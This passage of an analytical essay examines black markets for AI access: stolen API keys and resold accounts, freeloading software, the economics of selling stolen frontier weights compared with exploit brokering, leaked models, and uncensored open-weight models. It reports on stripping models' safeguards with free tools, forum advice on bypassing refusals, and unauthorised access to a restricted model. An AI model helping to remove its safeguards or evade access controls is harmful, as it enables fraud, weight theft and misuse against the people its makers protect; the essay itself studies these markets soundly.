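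That supplier made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 monthly payments of $60 to take in as much. Such bills measure the computing that thieves used, at list prices, and are a very poor guide to what they earned. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* described packages in which customers buy a fixed number of requests, each of which can use unlimited *tokens*, the fragments of words that AI companies count to measure use. Few businesses could afford to offer that if they paid for the tokens themselves, but resellers can because the bill goes to the victim.

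Resellers also get access through free credits. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who exploit free trials and resell the access at a profit, and others who hijack accounts. Reselling promotional credits may be harder to notice because no company receives an unexpected bill.

Advertised discounts vary widely. Techzine reported in early 2026 that one marketplace sold access at 40 to 60% below the list price. Jet Night's discount is 40 to 76%, depending on the legitimate plan used for comparison. Google's researchers found the largest discounts, of up to 97%, on darknet markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Financial Times published this finding in September 2026 alongside an interview with John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, and ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) summarised the article. At 97%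 off, a $200 monthly plan would cost $6. But 97% is the maximum, and the cheapest offers may well be the least likely to work.

Hultquist also described sellers who provide a new login for free if the AI company closes a customer's account. eSentire, another security company, found a more limited guarantee in an advertisement for shared ChatGPT Plus accounts. The seller charged $6.99 for one month, $14.99 for three, $24.99 for six and $34.99 for a year, and offered free replacement only during the first month. A year cost about as much as five single months. That would be a fair price if about 18% of accounts failed each month, but the seller may have just wanted the money early.

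A guarantee moves the risk of a ban from the customer to the seller. Suppose a stolen login costs the seller $3, the customer pays $20 a month and the AI company closes each account after ten days on average. The seller uses about three logins a month and keeps $11. If the company closes accounts after five days, the seller uses six and keeps $2. Customers may barely notice the faster bans until the seller raises the price or stops honouring the guarantee. Outages are another sign that sellers are under pressure. Jet Night announced several on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

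*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average marketplace prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Demand had grown sharply for logins to Gemini, Claude, and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Sales seem to have risen too. Kasada, which sells protection against automated abuse, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold each day in the first quarter of 2026 on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six a day three months earlier.

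If both prices and sales rise, demand is probably growing faster than supply, because extra supply alone would push prices down. The direction of the reported changes is more believable than their size, though. An average price can double because sellers start offering more expensive plans. Kasada also reports that supply was essentially flat, and sales can grow 640-fold from a flat supply only if almost all the earlier stock went unsold. A change in which accounts or marketplaces the company could see would explain part of the jump more simply.

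*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects the resale market to keep growing and criminals to prefer this kind of theft to cryptojacking. Google sells cloud security and owns Mandiant, which investigated the thefts, so its forecast calls for the same caution as those of other security companies. The incidents are still better evidence than advertisements because they left victims with bills.

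### Resellers who serve China

Another part of the trade hardly looks criminal to its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the use of their models in China, so people there cannot buy a subscription directly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Resellers like these advertise openly on the software site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and Telegram. They take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and pass each customer's request to the model through accounts registered abroad.

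Unlike sellers on darknet markets, the Beijing resellers rent offices and use payment apps tied to real identities, which suggests that they don't expect trouble from the local police. They also have less need for guarantors and forum courts, because a customer who pays through an ordinary shopping site can complain to the site, and a reseller with an office has something to lose by cheating customers.

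This trade exists because of a restriction on who may buy, and it would continue even if nobody wanted help with a crime. Better protection of corporate keys would hurt Jet Night, but it would not stop resellers who register accounts abroad and pay for them.

### Free access, repackaged

Many people avoid paying altogether. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that lets other programs use the free access a company offers on its own website or app. One project let coding tools use the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a free language model.

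The team began with 100 software projects, of which 76 met its definition, and used their features to search GitHub for more. It ended up with 513 projects that drew on 64 AI services. Just over half used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. About a fifth of the routes to a model could pick from or rotate among several accounts, which lets a user with enough accounts exceed one person's free allowance. Of the 62 services whose terms the team could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one such practice.

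Because 93.0% of the projects began in 2026, Hou and colleagues infer rapid growth. But a count at a single moment can exaggerate growth because it misses projects that have disappeared. If people created these projects at a constant rate and half of them vanished every three months, about nine in ten of those visible in November would still date from the same year. Abandoned projects often stay on GitHub for much longer than three months, so some of the growth is probably real, but the 93% figure can't be converted into a growth rate.

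The ten most popular projects had 89.0% of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The top project alone had 75,841. A few projects therefore matter far more than the total of 513 suggests. The projects are open-source software that people can run for themselves, not sellers, and the study left out any route that relied only on paid subscriptions or on the keys companies sell to developers. It therefore measures how many programmers want free AI and covers little of the trade in stolen keys.

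### How much of this is demand for crime?

None of these counts shows what buyers did with their access. A student who buys a stolen login to finish a programming assignment counts as one sale, just as a ransomware group does. The account theft is a crime in both cases, but only the ransomware group uses AI to commit another. Growth in stolen access is therefore much stronger evidence of growth in theft than of growth in AI-assisted crime.

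Prices give some indication of what buyers want. In 2023, WormGPT's seller asked €109 a month when an ordinary ChatGPT subscription cost $20, so its customers were paying extra for a chatbot advertised as willing to answer forbidden questions. Resold access costs less than the legitimate product, as one would expect if most buyers simply want a bargain. This evidence is only suggestive, because sellers who pay almost nothing for stolen keys will undercut one another even if every customer is a criminal who would pay more.

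The products in demand also suggest that many users may not be criminals. Google found strong demand for coding tools, which can help write malware but have far more ordinary users than criminal ones. The public chatbots that *Malla* examined on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site. The study takes this as a sign of alarming misuse, but the team had picked its candidates with a program that detects sexual and other unsuitable text, so many users may have wanted explicit stories or a chatbot that refused less often.

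Criminals do have their own reasons to buy access. A login in somebody else's name keeps their requests from being tied to their own identity, and a replacement guarantee gets them another account if that one is banned. Sophos has seen sellers broker keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on underground markets, and argues that defenders can usually afford better commercial tools, while criminals with little money look for practical ways to get access. Hultquist argues that if attackers pay a small fraction of the list price, they can run more attempts for the same money than defenders who pay full price.

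Some large buyers may want access for *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, rather than for cheap homework help or hacking. Google regularly sees distillation campaigns. Some involved more than 100 million prompts, and the people behind them used stolen logins, fraudulent accounts and intermediaries to hide where the requests came from. One such customer could use more access than thousands of ordinary users, so the share of buyers who are criminals may differ greatly from the share of requests that serve crimes.

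AI companies are in the best position to find out what buyers use stolen accounts for, because they can examine the requests that passed through accounts they know to be stolen. A breakdown by purpose would be more useful than another count of sales. If most buyers want cheaper access, the companies would take customers away from the resellers by lowering prices or offering larger free allowances, though neither would help people in countries where the companies refuse to sell.

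Even a small share of criminal buyers could matter. If 1% of the accounts that Kasada counted went to people who used them for further crimes, they would get about 38 accounts a day. The weekly total would exceed the number of people, roughly 200, who ever paid for the leaked "hacker AI" service built on a Mistral model.

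## The case for private sales of stolen weights

A stolen account works only until the AI company closes it, and the company can see what its user asks. Stolen weights have neither drawback, because the buyer runs the model on machines the company doesn't control. A third view of these markets is that the weights of *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given time, would trade the way secret software flaws do. Sellers would use brokers to reach a handful of rich buyers, charge high prices, and avoid public listings such as forum ads.

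A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of one. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. *Exploit brokers* buy zero-days and exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Leaked emails, published price lists and a criminal case provide a good deal of evidence about this trade, but none of it documents a private sale of frontier weights. The case for such sales therefore depends on how similar stolen weights are to the goods these brokers sell.

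### How an exploit changes hands

An exploit, like a jailbreak, is hard to demonstrate without revealing how it works. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) writes that customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before they buy it, and that it may lose its value while they hesitate. D'Antoine runs Margin Research, a company in the exploit business.

Sellers therefore describe the result and hold back the method. They say which software the exploit works on, what access it gives and how reliably it works. An interested buyer then tests it. The best record of such a test comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails as a case study of the market in *Hacking Team*. Many sellers dealt only with governments, so the company bought mainly from small, little-known suppliers. It offered to fly one of them to Milan to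 watch the test of his exploit for Flash, a browser add-on. According to a copy of the article that Misovic (2015) posted to a mailing list, the seller trusted the company to test the exploit without him, and the company had three days to do so.

Payment then comes in stages. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, lists two of this supplier's sales to Hacking Team. One exploit cost $45,000, half up front and the rest in two monthly instalments. Another cost $39,000, with 60% up front. The compilation contains errors, but these figures come from the leaked emails.

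Instalments protect the buyer if payments stop when the software's maker discovers the flaw. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20% each month. The seller of the $45,000 exploit gets $22,500 at once, with an 80% chance of the next $11,250 and a 64% chance of the last $11,250. The expected total is $38,700, so the seller bears part of the risk and has a reason not to sell a flaw that is about to become public.

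The price also depends on whether the buyer gets the exploit exclusively. Hacking Team's supplier charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, so he needed about three non-exclusive sales to earn the same money. Another seller offered only a 20% discount on a non-exclusive sale of a Firefox exploit, so two such sales would bring in more than one exclusive sale.

Few people know what a given secret is worth. According to the compilation, two US government agencies offered the security researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 and $80,000 for the same exploit. The $80,000 offer required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, and Miller eventually accepted $50,000 without that condition. Brokers earn their commission of around 15 to 17% partly by knowing who will pay.

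Weights would be easier to sell in one respect, because anyone can pay to use a released model through its maker's website. The buyer therefore knows how good the product is and only has to find out whether the seller has the file. Instalments would be harder to arrange because a stolen copy never stops working, though a buyer might make later payments depend on the file staying off the public internet.

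### What buyers pay

Exploits for known flaws have an open market because many computers go without updates for months. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied a Russian forum given the pseudonym RuMarket. Gaining access took about six months because the administrators required proof that applicants were active on related forums. Allodi then searched for CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws, and found 194 threads with about 3,000 posts. After excluding sellers the forum had banned or labelled "rippers" (scammers), the sample contained 89 exploits for 57 flaws, sold in 38 packages between 2010 and 2017.

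The 38 packages cost between $100 and $8,000, with a median of $1,500. Six were exploit kits, which customers rent for a week to a month, and their median price was $400. Kits became cheaper over time, while packages that combined exploits with malware became more expensive. Allodi also found that expensive exploits were less likely to turn up in mass attacks, so price limited how far they spread.

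The catalogue numbers helped buyers judge exploits they could not inspect. In a smaller sample of 19 advertisements, five of the nine that gave a CVE number showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that gave no details. The only advertisement for a zero-day showed no signs of a sale. These counts are tiny, and Allodi left zero-days out of the main study because RuMarket did not specialise in them. The study is good evidence that an open market with escrow and punishment for rippers can sell exploits, but it provides little evidence about zero-days.

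Brokers offer millions of dollars for secret exploits. Crowdfense, a broker founded in 2017, offered up to $3 million in 2019. By 2024 it offered up to $9 million for an exploit that takes over a phone through a text message without the owner touching anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. ForkLog reported in 2026 that Crowdfense would pay up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, said in September 2023 that it would pay up to $20 million.

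These prices are the most that brokers say they will pay, and they are poor evidence of what sellers received. According to the unsigned compilation, brokers have historically paid 30 to 70% of the advertised maximum. But Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, reported one firm's claim that its prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, another broker. Operation Zero's chief executive has also said that rivals pay more than they advertise, SecurityWeek reported. A price list may attract sellers or publicity without binding the broker. Some would-be buyers are not credible. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) traced a company offering millions for zero-days to two convicted felons who had previously run fake intelligence firms.

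Public listings are even less credible. In April 2026 someone offered an iPhone exploit for $17,000 with exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 without them, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The broker Crowdfense's maximum price was about 400 times the exclusive price. Someone with a working exploit would have had strong reason to approach a broker first, so the listing was probably false or greatly exaggerated. A forum post offering a frontier model's weights for a few thousand dollars would raise the same suspicion.

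Zero-days sell for high prices partly because they can stay secret for years. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 of them and found an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reported that a quarter were disclosed within 18 months and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The study estimated that somebody else had about a 5.7% chance per year of finding the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The data also could not show how often rival spies had found the same flaws and kept them secret.

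### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The closest known parallel to a theft of weights is the case of Peter Williams, who stole secret software from his employer and sold it abroad. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was an executive at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies and is owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) described the terms of his deals, based on the Statement of Offense, a court document filed with his guilty plea.

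In April 2022 Williams wrote to a Russian broker under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell one tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. The broker promised further payments once it had confirmed that the tool worked, and more if he kept it up to date. Williams signed a separate contract for each later sale. One included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Another, in December 2023, was worth $2 million, in line with an offer the broker had advertised publicly three months earlier. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, to be paid as $300,000 first and then two instalments of $100,000 each. FBI agents confronted him in August, before the final instalment was due.

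The contracts covered eight tools and promised more than $4 million, an average of about $500,000 each. Williams received about $1.3 million, and much of the money depended on later support or had not yet come due. The unsigned compilation divides the $1.3 million by eight and misleadingly cites the result, about $162,000 per exploit, as proof that brokers pay far less than they advertise.

Williams told the FBI that two of the tools alone were worth about $35 million, a figure prosecutors treated as Trenchant's loss. The eight contracts totaled little more than a tenth of that. A seller who paid nothing for the goods can accept far less than they cost the owner, especially if there are few buyers and approaching each new one risks arrest. By the same logic, weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train might sell for a few million.

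Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, well above what the broker paid him. He had unusually wide access to the company's isolated network and copied the tools onto a portable hard drive. When Trenchant began looking for the leak, it put him in charge of the investigation.

Williams lost control of the tools once he had sold them. He noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written, but kept selling. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that the US Treasury later named the Russian buyer as Operation Zero and said it had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions also covered a man suspected of belonging to Trickbot, a ransomware gang. This shows how close a broker to governments can be to ordinary criminals, though it does not prove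 that the gang got the tools.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He must also pay $11.3 million in restitution, Zero Day reported.

The charges against him became public three and a half years after his first sale. A sale of weights made in 2024 could therefore still be secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened.

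### Who could run a stolen model

The leading companies keep the size of their closed models secret, so any estimate of running costs has to assume one. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights with a little left over for running the model.

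If a chip rents for $3 an hour, running eight continuously for a month costs about $17,500. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, buying eight would cost $320,000. A model five times as large would need about 40 chips, which would cost roughly $88,000 a month to rent or $1.6 million to buy. Both chip prices are illustrative round numbers, and real prices change with demand. Even if they are wrong by a factor of three, running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one.

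A buyer would also need software that fits the model's internal design, which the thief may not have copied, and engineers to get it working. A thief from inside the company could also sell help with this, much as Williams sold support.

*States* could easily cover all of these costs. Their main reason to want weights is privacy. An intelligence agency that uses an American company's hosted model to look for flaws in American software reveals its work to the company. With the weights, the agency can work unobserved and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

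*Rival developers* have the chips and the staff, and could learn the most from the file. They could study how the model works or use it to train their own. But they also have the most to lose. Dozens of employees might have to know, and any of them could talk. The law behind the Operation Zero sanctions covers people who knowingly benefit from a major theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. A company with customers and banks abroad has good reason to fear such sanctions. It can also get part of the benefit through distillation, with less risk of prison.

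*Criminal groups* could afford the smaller server, but few would need it. WormGPT's known income in 2023 would not quite have covered the rent of $17,500 a month. A service with 175 customers paying $100 a month each would cover it, but would be hard to hide, because the developer whose weights were stolen could subscribe and compare the answers with its own model's. A gang that kept the model to itself would avoid this problem. But Jet Night sells stolen access for $60, so the server would be worth renting only for a gang that uses AI very heavily or badly wants to avoid both refusals and monitoring.

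*Individuals* could rent eight chips for ten hours for about $240, so they could use the weights if somebody else leaked them. Their obstacle is getting the file, because they could not pay enough to tempt someone in Williams's position.

So the likely buyers in a private sale are mainly states, along with companies that expect their own government to protect them. That fits the prediction of few buyers and high prices, but those buyers might not go to a broker.

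### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the exploit trade is legal. The unsigned compilation reports that the FBI paid Azimuth, which later became part of Trenchant, $900,000 in 2016 for a way into an attacker's iPhone. It also cites a leaked budget that gave the US National Security Agency $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities in 2013. Researchers can find flaws in software they have bought and sell those flaws to a government without stealing anything, so brokers can publish price lists and build reputations openly. If a company has kept its frontier weights secret, only that company can lawfully sell them, so a thief has no legal market in which to look up a price.

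The Operation Zero case shows that a broker with a public website will buy stolen goods, though Operation Zero may not have known who "John Taylor" was. A broker cannot tell from an exploit whether the seller found it or stole it, but a broker offered the weights of a leading closed model would know at once that they were stolen and whose they were.

Stolen weights are also in shorter supply. Anyone with enough skill can find a new flaw, but only a few companies and the data centres they use hold frontier weights, so there may be too few thefts to support specialist brokers. Williams started with a $240,000 deal and reached $2 million only after the broker had seen that his goods worked. Somebody who steals a single model can't build trust this way, although an employee with lasting access could sell each new version.

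A state may also prefer to steal the weights itself, by hacking the company or recruiting an employee, so that no broker has a copy to resell. Russia has capable hackers, yet prosecutors say Operation Zero had customers in the Russian government, so states evidently buy some things they might have obtained themselves. The Williams case could also support a different prediction, that an insider will deal directly with an intelligence agency in a transaction more like espionage than trade.

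Exclusivity matters less for weights than for exploits. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* calls exclusivity the entire source of a vulnerability's value, because the maker can fix a flaw once it becomes known. A stolen model keeps working no matter how many people have it. A rival developer would still pay more to be the only buyer, but an agency that wants help with hacking loses little if another agency has the same file. A seller could therefore supply several states, and copies could spread faster than the comparison with zero-days suggests. Each extra copy would also make a public leak more likely, and nobody would pay for the weights after a leak.

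Stolen weights differ from exploits most in how quickly they lose value. Positive Technologies estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks in about a year or less, while the zero-days in the RAND study lasted almost seven years on average. Exploits may now be losing value faster too. D'Antoine argues that AI models search popular software so thoroughly that a new exploit should be treated as a "half-day", valuable only briefly because others will probably find it soon. AISLE replies that prices for the best exploits would not have kept rising if AI had made them easy to find. Both companies sell security work and have an interest in the answer, and published maximum prices are weak evidence for either side.

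Stolen weights lose their value quickly, so selling them slowly and carefully is expensive. Suppose a stolen model is initially worth $1 million a month more to a buyer than the best free model, and this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over nine months. The file is worth $4.5 million on the first day, but only $2 million if the buyer and seller take three months to find each other, test the model and agree on terms.

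## The case for free copies replacing paid ones

The buyer's advantage in that example ends when a free model becomes as good as the stolen one. A fourth view of these markets predicts that uncensored models and leaked weights will mostly circulate for free, leaving sellers with little to offer except convenience.

The price of anything that costs almost nothing to copy depends on nobody giving it away. One person who wants attention, or who believes software should be free, can end the trade for everybody else by posting a copy. Suppose ten people hold a secret file, and each has a 5% chance of posting it publicly each month. The chance that the file is still private after six months is about 5%, compared with about 74% if only one person held it.

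### Three leaks without a known sale

NovelAI is a subscription website for writing stories and generating anime pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later someone broke into the company's systems, and the code and model files soon circulated through 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the thief, and there is no sign that anyone paid for the files.

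NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, responded with copyright complaints. It complained to Google on 12 November about an online notebook that distributed the leaked model, according to a copy of the complaint in the Hugging Face post *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a notice naming one project that linked to the leaked files and 23 copies of that project made by other users. The company said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

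NovelAI eventually published the weights of its oldest anime model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, itself, free for research and personal use. The file history dates the release to 20 August, apparently in 2024. The model was very probably among the leaked files, but by then the company had newer models to sell.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, free to selected researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, somebody posted the entire package on 4chan as a BitTorrent link, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy for a company to remove. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page.

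Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main website for publishing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests. The leaker, presumably someone with approved access, has not been identified, and again there is no known payment. LLaMA was a strong model for its time, beating OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tests in one comparison and Google's PaLM on all but two. Even so, a thief would have struggled to sell a file that Meta gave to approved researchers for free. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that anyone could download and most companies could use commercially.

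There is also no sign that anyone sold the Mistral model that leaked in late January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name Miqu, without explaining where it came from. A link appeared on 4chan, and people who tried the model noticed that its answers resembled those of the French company's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy's source. Mistral did not force the files offline, and Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

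These leaks are good evidence that people give weights away, but they can't show how often others sell them in private. Meta and Mistral had also given their files to outsiders, whereas far fewer people could leak a frontier model that a company keeps on its own servers.

### How many uncensored models are already free

People can get uncensored models without a leak, because anyone may download an open-weight model and change it. Two studies measured the supply on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 17,104 candidates and trained a program to infer which lacked safeguards, partly from the older models and training data used to build them.

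| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Found** | 8,608 repositories, up to September 2025 | 11,598 models, up to July 2025 |
| **Downloads** | 43.1 million | About 179 million |
| **Growth** | Fastest in late 2024, slower by mid-2025 | 42 new models in April 2023, 872 in March 2025 |
| **Tested** | 20 altered models, 5 ordinary ones | 84 uncensored models, 22 ordinary ones |
| **Harmful requests answered** | 80.0%, against 19.2% for ordinary models | 69.3%, against 23.1% for ordinary models |

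The download total for Lin and colleagues is their average of 15,461 per model multiplied by the number of models. It is four times Sokhansanj's total largely because their definition is broader and includes models that developers never trained to refuse. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of the downloads, and most of those ten are general-purpose models such as Mistral-7B, which few people download to get help with a crime.

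Sokhansanj's total is a better guide to demand for altered models, although it includes models labelled "roleplay", some of which are probably harmless. It is about the same as the 38.4 million downloads of one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither figure is the number of users, since one person may download the same file many times.

The number of models also overstates their variety. About three quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. The supply depends on a few volunteers. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts provided 85.8% of the downloads, and the busiest account hosted 1,593 repositories.

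Both studies measured whether models would answer, not how good the answers were. Lin and colleagues used 55 harmful requests and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. Uncensored models answered 89% of the malware requests. Sokhansanj used 50 requests and had GPT-5 classify the replies, after checking that it agreed with human judgment on 99.7% of a sample. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times their size. A small model that complies as often as a large one can still write much worse code, which fits the forum complaints about weak downloaded models.

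By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Altering a model this way once required a specialist, but free software now automates it.

### Free help on the forums

Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums. Only 32 concerned uncensored models, and 20 of those promoted applications built on such models. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. One user shared a script for a home-made "DarkGPT" and recommended models to use with it.

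Twelve posts are a small sample, but one good set of instructions can serve everyone who reads it. Free copies also avoid the lemon problem almost entirely, because someone who downloads a bad chatbot loses an afternoon rather than $100 and can try another. WYSU reported a more recent example found by the security company Alice. A forum member who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another member recommended a free tool for removing them.

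People still pay for models they could get for free. The sellers who admitted their criminal chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B were charging for a model with millions of free downloads. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites built on uncensored open models, and about 70% of the sites charged by subscription or by use. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

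One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It had renamed its models, which hid that they were free to download. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, which is a minimum count of paying customers. Customers also got voice calls and ready-made characters, so not knowing that the models were free does not explain all of the spending. Some people also pay because they can't run a model themselves, although the most common model size in Sokhansanj's data, about 8 billion parameters, fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

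Free copies therefore seem to lower the price of the file much more than the price of a service built around it. A seller can charge for running the model, but any rival can download the same one, so a seller who offers nothing else can't charge much more than the running costs for long.

### Why the gap limits the price

A buyer of stolen weights also has to compare them with free open-weight models, and the useful measure is how many months those models trail the best closed ones. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put the gap at less than a year, according to WYSU. A more recent estimate from Positive Technologies, dated December 2026, is 5 to 13 months, but it covers only hacking tasks.

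A longer gap between the stolen model and the free ones raises the price because the stolen model is further ahead on the day of the sale and stays ahead for longer. Suppose each month of lead is worth $100,000 a month to a buyer. A model 12 months ahead is then worth $1.2 million a month at first, and its advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over a year, for a total of about $7.2 million. A model six months ahead starts at $600,000 a month and keeps its advantage for half as long, so its total value is $1.8 million, a quarter as much.

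In general, if each month of lead is worth k dollars a month and the gap is g months, the file is worth kg²/2. That comes to $1.25 million and $8.45 million at the two ends of the Positive Technologies estimate, so uncertainty about the gap alone changes the price almost sevenfold.

The formula does not include training cost. If a company spent $500 million on a model that free ones will match in six months, a spy agency that steals it still gets only six months of advantage. Training cost does matter to a rival developer that would otherwise train a similar model itself, because it will not pay more for a stolen copy than its own would cost. But that rival can also wait for the free model or build on the free one it already has. A high training cost therefore overstates what a stolen model is worth to most buyers.

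The calculation assumes that open-weight models keep improving, which depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish them. About half of the uncensored repositories in Sokhansanj's data derived from Meta's Llama models. The share based on Alibaba's Qwen doubled to 32.1% after March 2025. If the companies that make the best open models kept their next ones private, nobody could take back the files already published, but the free supply would stop improving. Sokhansanj attributes the slower growth in 2025 to fewer notable new models to alter.

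### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can narrow the gap between their model and a stronger one without stealing its weights by training theirs on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The resulting model usually remains weaker than the original, but it can learn skills that would have cost much more to develop from scratch.

Distillation can also be cheap. At one cent per answer, 100 million answers would cost $1 million. Stolen weights bought for the same price would be an exact copy, but the buyer would first have to find a thief. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

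The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarised Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had extracted Claude's abilities through large networks of accounts. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

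The two sides also differ on how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a reason to prefer its own answer, since the role of distillation affects how much credit Chinese developers get for their progress.

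If the US official is right, a company that blocks distillation should expect more interest in stolen copies of its model. Suppose this widened the gap from six months to 12. By the earlier calculation, a stolen copy of the best closed model would become four times as valuable, and developers would lose their cheaper alternative to theft.

Distillation also adds to the supply of uncensored models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, so whatever their models learn from closed ones is soon available to anyone who wants to remove the refusals. Some distilled models also refuse less to begin with. One of the five unaltered models that Sokhansanj tested was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of its own larger model, R1. It complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while none of the others exceeded 18%. This is only one model, and DeepSeek's other training choices could explain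 the result, but a developer that copies only useful answers has no reason to copy the refusals.

### Abilities that no free model has

Even if free models trail by only several months on average, they can lack a particular ability entirely. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) noted that Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. Ordinary customers could not buy access to it at any price or download a similar model.

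According to Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly used the model anyway, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from earlier leaks about the company's habits. They did not get the weights, and their access came through a member's job rather than a purchase. But they went to this trouble while thousands of uncensored models were available free, so those models were evidently no substitute for what they wanted.

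If the estimate of 5 to 13 months holds, free models would match Mythos Preview on hacking tasks between September 2026 and May 2027. For many purposes, a criminal could wait until then, but not to look for secret software flaws, because defenders are using the best closed models to find and repair the same flaws. Security researchers told WYSU that this may give companies with closed models an advantage over attackers with open ones. By the time a free model can find a particular flaw, the software's maker may have fixed it months earlier.

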